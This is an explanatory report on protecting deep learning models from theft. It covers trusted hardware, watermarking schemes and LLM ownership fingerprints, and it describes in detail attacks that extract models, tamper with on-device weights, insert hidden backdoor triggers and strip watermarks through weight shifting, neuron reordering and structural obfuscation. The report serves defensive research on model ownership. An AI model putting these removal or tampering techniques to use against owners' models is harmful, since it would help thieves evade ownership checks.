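# Watermarking and trusted hardware for protecting deep learning models: what each defends against and where each fails

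## Deep learning models as property, and the ways they are stolen

A deep learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers fitted to examples during training. Such models recognise faces and road signs, filter spam, and translate and write text. Many are commercial property. A company pays to build one, then earns the money back by selling access to it or shipping it inside a product. But a finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains the file, or rebuilds something close to it, has the product without paying to develop it. Owners rely on two main technical protections. A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a stolen copy. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is hardware that runs a model while hiding its numbers from whoever controls the machine.

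### What there is to steal

A model consists of an architecture and its parameters. The architecture is how many layers the network has, how they connect and which operations they perform. The parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write a single layer as f(a) = g(Aa + B). The layer takes a list of numbers a from the previous layer, multiplies it by a table of weights A, adds another list of numbers B, and passes the result through a fixed function g, which often just replaces negative values with zero. Training repeatedly runs examples through all the layers, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts A and B slightly to reduce the error.

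A model's architecture and weights together define a function that assigns an output to every possible input. An image classifier, for instance, turns a picture into a probability for each label. A thief can copy the weights or rebuild the function without copying them.

Either way the thief spends far less than the owner did. Jagielski and colleagues cite a Google model with 340 million parameters, small by current standards, that cost 61,000 dollars in hardware per training run. They add that searching for a good architecture and good training settings often costs more than the final run, and that collecting the data costs money too. Asokan's *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* also includes the cost of labelling the data and of the expertise needed to choose the training method. Someone who copies the file avoids all these costs. At four bytes per weight, 340 million weights fill about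 1.4 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. Someone who rebuilds the function must pay for queries and a training run, but gets the labels from the original model.

The source model is the owner's original. A surrogate model is one that someone makes from it without permission, by modifying its weights or by training another model on its outputs.

### Who can read the weights

Someone with white-box access can read a model's weights and the intermediate values it computes, while someone with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Who has which kind of access depends mostly on where the model runs.

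Many owners keep the model on their own servers and sell its answers through an API, an interface that customers' software sends requests to over a network. Customers then have black-box access, and only the owner's staff or an intruder in the owner's systems can read the weights. Asokan lists hosting behind a firewall among the measures that counter outright white-box theft.

Other owners rent a machine in the cloud. Their customers still have only black-box access, but the cloud provider controls the physical machine and its management software, so it could read the weights from memory or disk. An intruder in the provider's systems could do the same. Fireworks AI, a US start-up that runs models for other companies, told customers in October 2026 that it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. On 10 November it disclosed that intruders had reached some customers'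 datasets and incomplete model weights, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). Between the two statements, the intruders had used a security incident at Fireworks' own cloud supplier to enter its development machines, so the secrecy of the weights had depended on that supplier as well as on Fireworks.

Phones, cars and cameras often run the model themselves, which keeps personal data on the device, shortens the delay and works without a connection. The weights are then stored on the customer's hardware. The shipped file contains the network's structure, its trained weights, a specification of inputs and outputs, and extras such as label lists and vocabularies (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Anyone can install the app on their own phone and take it apart, so without further protection every customer has white-box access to the model.

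### Unprotected models on devices

Developers can encrypt a model file or scramble its structure before they ship it, but many do neither. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a systematic review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), cites a count from *SoK*, an earlier survey by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024). Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 to 2023 and found some 16,500 models in them. A tool that does little more than unpack an app and look for model files recovered 48.81% of the models in readable form. After the researchers removed duplicates, about 3,000 distinct models remained and the share fell to 33.83%.

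The drop means that unprotected files recur across apps more than protected ones do. Some of the unprotected files are probably free public models, which developers reuse widely and have no need to hide. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to proprietary models, though it may still be too high.

According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on decompiling models, Sun and colleagues found in 2021 that 41% of machine-learning apps left their models unprotected, and that 66% of the protected ones were still vulnerable to extraction. Encryption leaves a weakness because an app has to decrypt its model into memory before running it. Nayan and colleagues tried to exploit this on ten encrypted models from their own collection but recovered none in full. Some apps resisted the inspection tool, while others required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account before they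 would run the model. A thief with one valuable target could put more effort into overcoming these obstacles.

Nayan and colleagues suspect that so many developers skip encryption because the available tools fit too few cases. Most tools work only with one vendor's software, and the research prototypes concentrate on TensorFlow, which accounted for about 7% of the models the researchers had collected. Speed does not explain the omission, since they estimate that encrypting and decrypting a two-megabyte file takes about a tenth of a second on a Pixel 6 phone.

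Large vendors also leave weights readable. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found that 368 contained learned weights in plaintext, with no encryption that their analysis recognised. These figures count files, not distinct models, because Apple ships identical files on several platforms.

### What an attacker may want

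The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. White-box and black-box access describe the attacker's capabilities and knowledge, but goals vary more.

The simplest way to steal a model is to read its weights, after which the thief can run the model without paying, study it and alter it. The loss grows if the copy circulates. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, describe a customer who obtains a model lawfully, under a restrictive licence or for a fee, and then resells it through their own API. They distinguish this customer from an attacker who only had access to the owner's paid API and rebuilt the model from its answers. The difference affects how ownership can later be proved, because a resold copy still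 contains the owner's weights, perhaps altered, and may still carry a mark in them. A rebuilt model has new weights, so only a mark in the model's behaviour could have carried over.

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes model extraction as cloning a deployed model by querying it repeatedly, and notes that the attacker needs neither the parameters nor the training data. The attacker can then analyse the copy offline or retrain it for harmful uses, free of the original service's access controls and usage limits. Extraction uses distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which is an ordinary way to make a smaller model when the owner permits it. US agencies say that six China-based firms have used distillation without permission, and on a large scale, against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn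 of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

An attacker who can write to the model file may prefer to tamper with it. On a virtual iPhone with Apple's protections disabled, Agyemang and colleagues overwrote 16 bytes, equivalent to four weights, in a model that decides whether to group a user's events or show the most recent one. Seven of eight test inputs then produced the opposite choice, and the eighth produced a tie. Nothing in the code they inspected checked the weights before use. A restart undid the change because the system reseals its files at boot, so the demonstration applies to an attacker who already has deep control of the device. Models in apps can be easier to attack. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite DeepPayload, an attack that inserts a hidden trigger into a finished model and worked on 54 of 116 Android apps.

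Other attackers target the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was among the training examples. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct examples from a model's outputs or internal values. These attacks harm the people in the data, and the model's owner may be held responsible. White-box access makes both attacks easier, and so does a good surrogate, which the attacker can probe without limit.

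### How close a copy comes

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of extraction attacker, who need different kinds of copy. Thieves want a working product, while reconnaissance attackers want a stand-in for the model on which to prepare another attack.

A thief needs a copy with high accuracy, which is the probability that copy(x) = y, where y is the true label of an input x. An attacker who uses the copy for reconnaissance needs high fidelity, which is the probability that copy(x) = source(x), including on inputs that the source gets wrong. Suppose that the source model mislabels 10 pictures out of 100 and that a copy mislabels 10 others. Both are 90% accurate, but they agree on only 80 pictures. The copy would serve a thief well, but it would be less useful for designing adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that cause a wrong answer. Adversarial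 examples transfer better to the source when the two models make the same mistakes.

High fidelity is hard to reach by training alone. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all the training data and training settings, yet the copy matched the source on at most 93.4% of inputs. Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. A copy can agree with its source on nearly every ordinary photograph but differ on unusual ones.

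Functional equivalence requires that copy(x) = source(x) for every possible input. Even then, the weights may differ. If the network's function g only replaces negatives with zero, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and added constant by any positive number c, and divide its outgoing weights by c, without changing the network's outputs. Reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change the outputs either. So no number of queries can reveal which of the many equivalent sets of weights the owner holds, and comparing two files number by number can miss a copy. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. In practice, people test whether the networks agree on a sample of inputs.

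### Prevention, detection and deterrence

A TEE is meant to prevent theft. It is an isolated area of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner and operating system are not supposed to read or alter. In Intel's version, SGX, this area is called an enclave. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code running there, and the model's owner checks it before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. If the isolation holds, a cloud provider or phone owner who would otherwise have white-box access has only black-box access.

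To watermark a model, the owner places a secret mark in its weights or its behaviour, for example by training it to give unusual, pre-arranged answers to a secret set of inputs. This leaves the weights as exposed to theft as before, but the owner can check a suspect model for the mark and declare it a copy if enough of the mark is present. Checking behaviour requires only queries, while checking the weights requires white-box access to the suspect model, which Lederer and colleagues consider often unrealistic.

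Nayan and colleagues illustrate prevention with an imaginary contest over a health app. The attacker unpacks the app and finds only an encrypted file. She runs the app and searches the phone's memory, but the defender has put the model in a TEE. She watches the traffic between the TEE and the rest of the phone, so the defender shuffles it. Then she sends chosen inputs and trains her own model on the answers, so the defender makes some answers misleading. The earlier defenses hide only things customers don't need to see, but customers rely on the answers, so falsifying some of them risks harming honest users too.

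When prevention fails, an owner can still try to detect the theft, either by noticing suspicious queries during an extraction or by using a watermark to recognise a surrogate once it is in use. Lederer and colleagues call ownership verification a weak form of protection because the owner must already know of or at least suspect the misuse, and must get some access to the suspect model. The owner may never have that chance if the thief keeps the copy for private use.

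Deterrence is the hope that would-be thieves will not steal a model if they expect to be exposed. Asokan turns to it after judging that hardware and cryptography are not enough to stop extraction through an API, and that current attempts to block or detect such extraction are ineffective. Deterrence requires an ownership test that a thief cannot evade and that a dishonest accuser cannot manipulate to frame an innocent developer. Asokan thinks existing schemes still need work on both counts.

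## How a watermark is put into a model and read back

The owner has to prepare an ownership test before any theft takes place, usually while the model is still in training. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, define a watermarking scheme as two procedures that share a secret key T:

- Embed(T, m, M) takes the key, a message m and the source model M, and returns a marked model.
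- Extract(T, M′) takes the key and any model M′, and returns a message.

The message m is a string of bits, and the key may be a table of random numbers, a set of images or both. To test a suspect model, the owner runs Extract on it and computes the share of the extracted bits that match m. If 230 of 256 bits match, the share is about 0.90. The owner declares the suspect a copy if the share reaches the decision threshold. Extract returns a string even from an unmarked model, and an unrelated model will match about half of a random message by chance, so the threshold must be well above one half.

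*A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) distinguishes zero-bit watermarks, which show only that a mark is present, from multi-bit watermarks, which carry information such as the owner's signature. With a multi-bit watermark, the owner can also put a different serial number in each customer's copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the customer who received it.

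Lukas and colleagues list six requirements for an ideal scheme. Fidelity means that the mark barely changes the model's accuracy. Robustness means that surrogate models, which are derived from the source model, still carry the mark, and integrity means that independently trained models do not. Capacity is the length of the message the scheme can hold. Efficiency means that Embed and Extract take little time, and undetectability means that the mark is hard to find without the key.

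Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. Boenisch gives the extreme case of a test that declares every model a copy, which would catch every stolen model but also flag every honestly developed one. Similarly, a zero-bit scheme whose Extract procedure always returned the expected message would survive every attack but provide no evidence of ownership. A robustness figure therefore means little without an integrity figure.

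### A message in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, wrote a message into the weights of an image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as automobiles and airplanes. The classifier applies filters, small blocks of weights that slide across the picture and respond to patterns such as edges. In the main experiment, the marked layer had 64 filters of 576 weights each.

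Extraction takes three steps:

1. Average the 64 filters position by position, which leaves 576 averaged weights, w₁ to w₅₇₆.
2. Multiply these averages by a secret matrix X, which has one row for each bit of the message and one column for each average. This gives one sum per bit.
3. Read the sign of each sum. Bit j is 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging the filters protects the message from a thief who reorders them, because their average is the same in any order. The matrix X is the secret key. Uchida and colleagues drew its entries at random from a normal distribution, so every bit depends on all 576 averages.

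Ordinary training would leave the signs to chance. To obtain the signs that spell out the message, the owner adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

E_R(w) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)]

Here E₀ is the usual measure of error on the network's task, bⱼ is the bit the owner wants, and yⱼ = 1/(1 + exp(−Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ)) converts the j-th sum to a number between 0 and 1. E_R is large when the sums have the wrong signs and approaches zero as they move further to the correct side. The constant λ, which Uchida and colleagues set to 0.01, determines how much weight E_R has relative to E₀.

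Suppose a layer has two filters of four weights each, (0.4, −0.3, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.0), which average to (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1). The owner wants to embed the message 101 and has a secret matrix with three rows, simplified here to whole numbers. The first row gives 1×0.2 + 2×(−0.1) − 1×0.3 + 1×0.1 = −0.2, so the first bit is 0 when it should be 1.

| Secret row | Sum before | Bit before | Bit wanted | Sum after one step | Bit after |
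|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, −1, 1) | −0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| (−1, 1, 1, 2) | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | −0.22 | 0 |
| (2, −1, 1, −1) | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

One training step on the extra term alone, with a step size of 0.1, changes the averages to about (0.38, −0.08, 0.22, 0.01). The first changes most because its multiplier is positive in the two rows whose sums should be positive and negative in the row whose sum should be negative, so raising it improves all three bits. The bits read from the layer are now 101, but the first sum is only just above zero, and that bit still adds about 0.69 to E_R. Further steps would raise that sum, so that the bit could survive small changes to the weights. In real training, the task error E₀ acts on the same weights at the same time.

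Four adjustable weights can easily satisfy three conditions on signs. When a message has more bits than the layer has averages, the conditions begin to conflict. Uchida and colleagues put 2,048 bits into a layer with 1,152 averages. The network then got 8.93% of test pictures wrong, up from 7.98% with a 256-bit message. When they put the same 2,048 bits into a layer with 2,304 averages, the error was 7.75%.

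Embedding the message during training works better than adjusting the signs afterwards. Uchida and colleagues first tried adjusting the signs in a finished network with an error of 8.04%. A weak adjustment left 32.4% of the bits wrong, and one strong enough to correct every bit raised the error to 10.57%. When they embedded the message during training instead, all 256 bits were correct and the error was 7.97%. They attribute this to large networks having many different sets of weights that do the task about equally well, so the extra term only has to guide training to a set with the right signs.

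An owner can still add the mark to an already trained model by training it further on the task. This worked even when the network's own predictions replaced the original labels, so a distribution platform could mark a model on the owner's behalf.

The choice of key matrix affects how easily an outsider can notice the watermark. Uchida and colleagues also tried a simpler matrix that tied each bit to a single averaged weight. Many weights in the layer then grew large and formed a peak visible to anyone who plotted them. The random matrix spread the message so thinly that the distribution of weights hardly changed.

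To check a suspect model, the owner needs the matrix, the message and white-box access to the marked layer, but does not have to run the network.

### A message in the activations

*DeepSigns* (Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) places the message in a hidden layer's activations, the intermediate values it computes for a given input. Weights are fixed after training, but activations vary with the input, so the message appears only when someone feeds in the right pictures.

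The owner chooses one or more classes, say trucks, and sets aside some training pictures of them, about 1% of the training data in the experiments. Each picture produces a list of activations at the chosen layer. Pictures of the same class produce similar lists, which form a cluster whose centre is their average. The owner multiplies the centre by a secret matrix and reads one bit from the sign of each number in the result, much as in the method of Uchida and colleagues. With s classes and N bits per centre, the message has s × N bits.

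Embedding requires two additional terms in training. One term penalises wrong bits and has the same form as E_R above. The other keeps the clusters tidy:

Σ‖μᵢ − fᵢ(x)‖² − Σ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²

In this formula, μᵢ is the centre of a chosen class, fᵢ(x) is the list of activations for one picture x of that class, and μⱼ is the centre of a class that carries no message. Minimising the expression moves each picture's activations towards the centre of its class and moves that centre away from the others. The average then depends less on which pictures the owner uses.

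The scheme stored up to 64 bits in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and up to 128 bits in the CIFAR-10 networks. Longer messages lowered accuracy and caused bit errors.

To extract the watermark, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues have the owner send the key pictures to a remote service and collect the activations. But an ordinary prediction service returns only the final answer, so in practice the verifier needs white-box access, and Lukas and colleagues classify the scheme as white-box. The verifier also needs the key pictures, so the owner has to keep that part of the training data.

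### Triggers and pre-arranged answers

A watermark in the model's behaviour can be read without white-box access. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) gave each of 100 abstract images, called the trigger set, a random label and trained a classifier to give those labels. One swirl of shapes, for example, was labelled "automobile". During training on CIFAR-10, they added two trigger images to every batch of 100 ordinary ones.

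The marked networks gave the assigned label for all 100 triggers. Unmarked networks did so for 7% of the triggers on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and none on ImageNet (about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes), which is roughly what guessing would give. Finished models that were then trained on the triggers also gave the assigned label for all 100, but watermarks present from the start of training generally survived later changes better.

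Security researchers call such hidden behaviour a backdoor and normally regard it as sabotage. It works because a large network has far more weights than its task requires. Specifying one of ten labels for each of 100 images takes about 332 bits, while the 18-layer network that Adi and colleagues used has about 11 million weights. The triggers also look nothing like the photographs the model will see in use, so training can change the answer for an abstract image and leave the answers for cars and birds almost unchanged. Accuracy falls if the trigger set grows too large.

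Darvish Rouhani and colleagues use a separate scheme to mark the output layer. They generate random images and keep those whose activations fall where the network has seen few training examples. They give these images random labels and train the network further at a tenth of the original learning rate. They start with 20 times as many candidates as they need, then select as triggers only images to which the marked network gives the assigned label and the unmarked network does not.

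Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, proposed three kinds of trigger. A patent by four of the same researchers, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*, gives an example of each:

- A content trigger adds something meaningful to ordinary pictures. The owner puts a "TEST" logo on photographs of cars and trains the model to answer "airplane" for them. Cars without the logo are still "automobile".
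- An unrelated trigger comes from outside the model's task, such as a handwritten "1" that the model learns to call an airplane.
- A noise trigger is an ordinary picture with random speckle added, again with the label "airplane".

In Zhang's schemes all the triggers share one target label, whereas Adi and colleagues draw a separate label for each image. A shared label allows the network to learn a rule, such as that the logo means "airplane", instead of memorising each picture. The owner can then put the logo on a fresh photograph for each test. Gu and colleagues note that a network trained on noise triggers may memorise the exact speckle or learn to react to any speckle with the same statistics. In the second case, a stranger's grainy photograph could set off the watermark by accident.

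To check a suspect model, the owner sends the triggers through its API and counts how many come back with the labels the owner assigned to them. Gu and colleagues expect one or a few queries to be enough, and also suggest sending a picture without the trigger to confirm that the service normally labels it correctly. A single wrong label is weak evidence, because models that were not stolen make mistakes too. Adi and colleagues use all 100 triggers, and have the owner publish a sealed cryptographic record of them beforehand so that nobody can invent a trigger set after seeing a model.

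A behaviour watermark can also carry a longer message. In Blackmarks, one of the schemes that Lukas and colleagues describe, the owner divides the class labels into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1. The triggers are adversarial examples, and the owner trains the model so that its predicted label for each trigger falls in the intended group. Each prediction gives the verifier one bit. These triggers depend on the trained model, so the owner can make them only after an initial round of training.

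### What embedding costs

The schemes' inventors report almost no loss of accuracy. The table gives their own measurements, as the percentage of test images labelled correctly, for watermarks embedded during training or added afterwards.

| Scheme | Data | Unmarked | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues, 256 bits in weights | CIFAR-10 | 91.96 | 92.03 |
| Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, 128 bits in activations | CIFAR-10 | 91.42 | 92.02 |
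| Adi and colleagues, 100 triggers | CIFAR-10 | 93.42 | 93.81 |
| Adi and colleagues, 100 triggers | CIFAR-100 | 74.01 | 73.67 |
| Adi and colleagues, 100 triggers | ImageNet | 66.64 | 66.51 |
| Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, 20 triggers | ImageNet | 74.72 | 74.21 |

Some marked models score slightly higher than unmarked ones. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues suggest that this is because the extra training terms discourage the network from fitting its training data too closely. Differences of a few tenths of a point may also be chance, since two training runs of the same network rarely end with the same accuracy.

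Lukas and colleagues found somewhat larger accuracy losses when they implemented eleven schemes themselves. Most schemes lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. DeepMarks, another scheme that uses the weights, lowered it the least on both. The activation scheme of Darvish Rouhani and colleagues lowered accuracy by more than three points on ImageNet, where they had reported results only for their trigger version. The figures from Lukas and colleagues are the better guide for an owner choosing between schemes, because one team measured them all with the same networks and data.

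The same study timed the embedding on a single graphics processor. Training an unmarked model took about one hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, embedding marks in weights or activations took about 9% of the training time, or roughly five minutes, and embedding triggers like those of Adi and Zhang took about 20%, or twelve minutes. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues report a much smaller overhead than 9% for their method, "as low as 2.2%", but that was their best case.

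On ImageNet, the slowest scheme was an entangled watermark, which ties the triggers closely to the model's ordinary task. It added a little more than 1.6% to the four-day training run, or over an hour and a half of computing. The timings exclude DAWN, which alters a few answers while the model is in service and so adds a small overhead to every query.

### Ownership fingerprints in language models

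Large language models create a similar need. Developers often publish a model's weights under a licence. Others adapt the model and offer the result through an API, which leaves the original developer with only black-box access. Researchers usually call the marks used in this situation fingerprints. Boenisch reserves that word for features that a model has without anyone putting them there, so this report counts a fingerprint that the owner trains into a language model as a watermark.

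Most existing fingerprints adapt the trigger set to text. The owner trains the model to give fixed replies to a few secret prompts: a meaningless phrase, for instance, might always produce the same unlikely word. Verification is again a matter of counting. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), the owner keeps a private list in which each entry has a prompt pᵢ, the source model's normal answer yᵢ, and a different target answer tᵢ. The owner sends each prompt to the suspect, picks out the answer from the text of the reply, and computes

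TA = (1/n) × (number of prompts for which the suspect's answer is tᵢ)

If 17 of 20 prompts produce their targets, TA is 0.85. The owner declares the suspect a derived model if TA reaches a threshold fixed in advance. The test is meant to recognise descendants of the source model, including altered ones, so it does not require identical weights.

A fingerprint made of a few memorised replies can disappear if those replies change when someone adapts the model. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) proposes SIMPRINT to address this fragility. The owner encodes a signature as a structured pattern in the meaning of many replies, then trains the model to follow the pattern while changing its normal behaviour as little as possible. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it natural-looking questions and reconstructs the signature from its replies. The method treats these replies as noisy readings of the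 signature because some may deviate from the pattern.

PROSE, the method in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), also relies on meaning instead of exact wording. Its secret is a set of templates for the content of a reply's conclusion, each tied to particular subject areas. The owner generates example replies that follow the templates, checks their structure, and mixes them into the data for further training. To verify the watermark, the owner asks ordinary questions that were not in that data, looks for the templates in the conclusions, and combines the results statistically, so no single reply has to be proof on its own.

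Both designs make the test harder for a thief to spot, since the owner's questions resemble those of any customer. A service that refused strange prompts would block a meaningless trigger phrase but let these questions through. However, fidelity is more of a concern, because a pattern spread across a subject area also reaches ordinary users who ask about that subject, whereas a secret prompt affects only the replies to that prompt. *The Shape of Ownership* reports that the marked replies remain fluent and relevant, and that the templates are compatible with the model's reasoning and its answers to tasks.

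## How watermarks are removed

A thief who has a watermarked model wants to remove the watermark without losing accuracy. Since the thief could avoid the watermark by training a model independently, a removal attack is worthwhile only if it costs clearly less than that and the resulting surrogate model still performs its task. The thief only has to remove enough of the watermark that the share the owner recovers falls below the decision threshold.

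### Three kinds of attack

Lukas and colleagues divide removal attacks into those that alter the model's inputs, those that modify its weights, and those that train a new model on its outputs.

The thief can alter inputs by running the stolen model on a server behind a filter that, for example, blurs each picture, adds noise or compresses it as a JPEG. A filtered photograph of a car still looks like a car, but the filter may erase a faint secret pattern on a trigger image. This takes no training or data, though the thief must have the model itself, which Lukas and colleagues count as white-box access. Filtering inputs leaves any watermark in the weights untouched.

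White-box access also lets the thief change the weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, which moves the weights away from the values that encode the mark. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Fine-pruning, a refinement, switches off neurons that ordinary pictures hardly activate, on the assumption that they respond to the triggers, and then fine-tunes the model to recover the lost accuracy. Overwriting embeds a second mark using the owner's method but a different key. Most of these attacks need some pictures of the kind the model was built for.

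Training a fresh model usually takes only black-box access. The thief sends pictures to the source model and trains a new network on the answers. The new network reproduces a watermark in the source model's behaviour only if those answers reflect it. In transfer learning, one version of this attack, the thief starts with a network trained on other pictures, which saves time because that network can already detect edges and textures.

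### Eleven schemes on trial

The inventors of watermarking schemes had mostly tested them against a few attacks each. In a 2022 study at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes against many more. Three of these, Uchida's, Darvish Rouhani's and DeepMarks, hide the mark in the model's weights or activations. The other eight mark the model's behaviour. They include the trigger sets of Adi and of Zhang, Blackmarks, the entangled watermark, and DAWN, which falsifies a few answers while the model is in service.

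The tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Attackers who modified weights had a third of the training images, and the owner had the rest. Attackers who trained a fresh model could use all the images, labeled by the source model. An attack succeeded if the recovered share of the mark fell below the threshold and the attacker's model was at most five percentage points less accurate than the marked model.

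An owner can adjust the scheme, for example by embedding the mark more strongly, and a thief can adjust the attack, for example by pruning harder. Lukas and colleagues modeled these choices as a two-player game in which the thief scores zero if the attack fails and the accuracy of the stolen copy if it succeeds. The owner picks the settings that minimize the thief's best score. If the thief's best attack yields a watermark-free copy with 93% accuracy under one setting and 90% under another, the owner chooses the second. The scheme has still failed, because it counts as robust only if some setting defeats every attack.

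None of the eleven schemes passed, but no single attack removed every mark on both datasets. Transfer learning came closest, but the noise triggers and Blackmarks survived it on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues write that it removed all the marks on CIFAR-10, though their detailed results show that DAWN survived. They removed DAWN on CIFAR-10 by querying the protected model with several cropped or flipped versions of each picture and averaging the answers, which diluted the false ones. Transfer learning followed by label smoothing, which trains the surrogate to be less certain of its labels, removed all eleven marks on both datasets, so a thief who used this combination would not need to know which scheme the owner had chosen.

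| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to the best attack | under 1 point | up to 3 points for the entangled watermark, up to 2 for the rest |
| Pictures needed for transfer learning | about 5,000 | at least 500,000 |
| Pictures needed to retrain from scratch | about 20,000 | at least 500,000 |
| Time for transfer learning, as a share of the time to train an unmarked model | about 40% | about 25% |

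Modifying weights was much faster than training a fresh model, and it removed every mark except the entangled one on ImageNet. Altering inputs was the weakest approach. It often damaged a mark without removing it, although blurring the images or rebuilding them with another network defeated Adi's triggers and the noise triggers on CIFAR-10.

Computing power was hardly an obstacle for the attackers, since training the ImageNet model from scratch cost about $43 at the cloud prices of the time, and transfer learning cost about $10. Collecting enough data was a bigger obstacle, especially for ImageNet. The 5,000 pictures used for CIFAR-10 are a tenth of its training set, while the 500,000 used for ImageNet are about two-fifths. When the attackers trained a copy on pictures from an unrelated collection, most watermarks survived on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet copy was too inaccurate to be useful.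 An owner whose data are hard to collect is therefore better protected than the CIFAR-10 results suggest.

### Reordered neurons and shifted filters

Two of the successful attacks exploit the way white-box schemes read their message. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues average a layer's activations over the key pictures and multiply the result by a secret matrix, which works only if the neurons stay in order. Suppose two neurons have average activations of 0.8 and 0.1, and a row of the matrix is (1, −2). The sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the bit is 1. If the thief swaps the neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network still computes the same outputs, but the sum becomes 0.1 − 1.6 = −1.5, and the bit becomes 0. Of the eleven schemes, this was the only one that reordering defeated. Reordering takes almost no time and doesn't reduce the network's accuracy.

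Uchida and colleagues had guarded against reordered filters by averaging them before reading the message. Lukas and colleagues turned the average itself into the target. Their attack, weight shifting, replaces each filter Wᵢ in a layer with

W′ᵢ = Wᵢ − λ₁W̄ − λ₂A

where W̄ is the average filter, A is random noise, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two changes. Apart from the noise, the new average is (1 − λ₁)W̄. If λ₁ is 1.5, the average becomes −0.5W̄ and every sum changes sign. In the worked example of the previous section, the sums 0.01, −0.22 and 1.05 spelled out 101. They would become −0.005, 0.11 and −0.525, which spell out 010.

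The network can tolerate this because positive and negative weights largely cancel in the average. If the 64 weights at one position were independent and centred on zero, their average would typically be about an eighth the size of a single weight. Each filter therefore changes only slightly, and a round of fine-tuning recovers the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning and pruning had failed against this scheme because they disturb the weights in no particular direction, while weight shifting directly targets the signs. Weight shifting was the only weight modification that removed the mark on both datasets. Flipping every bit would look suspicious because an unrelated model matches about half of them, so a careful thief would set λ₁ near 1 and leave the signs to chance.

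### Rewriting the network's structure

Reordering neurons is one of many ways to change a network's weights without changing its outputs. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, add dummy neurons, which have no net effect on the output. The crudest kind has outgoing weights of zero, which anyone who inspects the network can spot. Splitting a real neuron in two is harder to spot. If the neuron's outgoing weight is 0.6, the thief replaces it with two neurons that have the same incoming weights but outgoing weights of 1.0 and −0.4. For any activation a, the next layer receives 1.0a − 0.4a = 0.6a, as before. The thief can then rescale the new neurons and shuffle them among the old ones.

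The attack adds neurons to the model and needs no data, training or knowledge of the watermarking scheme. Yan and colleagues used it on nine white-box schemes, including those of Uchida and Darvish Rouhani, and accuracy did not change. In most cases, adding fewer than 5% extra neurons made the watermark unreadable. Often the owner's procedure for reading it could not run, because the secret matrix no longer had the right number of columns for the enlarged layer. Even when Yan and colleagues cut the layers back to size by discarding the neurons with the smallest weights, the recovered message was still close to random.

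A more capable defender knows the attack and merges neurons whose incoming weights are proportional. In tests, this removed the dummy neurons but did not recover the message, because the defender could not tell how the thief had rescaled the remaining neurons. An owner, who always has the original model, can compare it with the suspect model to work out the neurons' order and scale. The attack therefore defeats the published procedures for reading these marks more than it prevents owners from proving ownership by other means. However, the owner would have to show the original weights to whoever judges the dispute.

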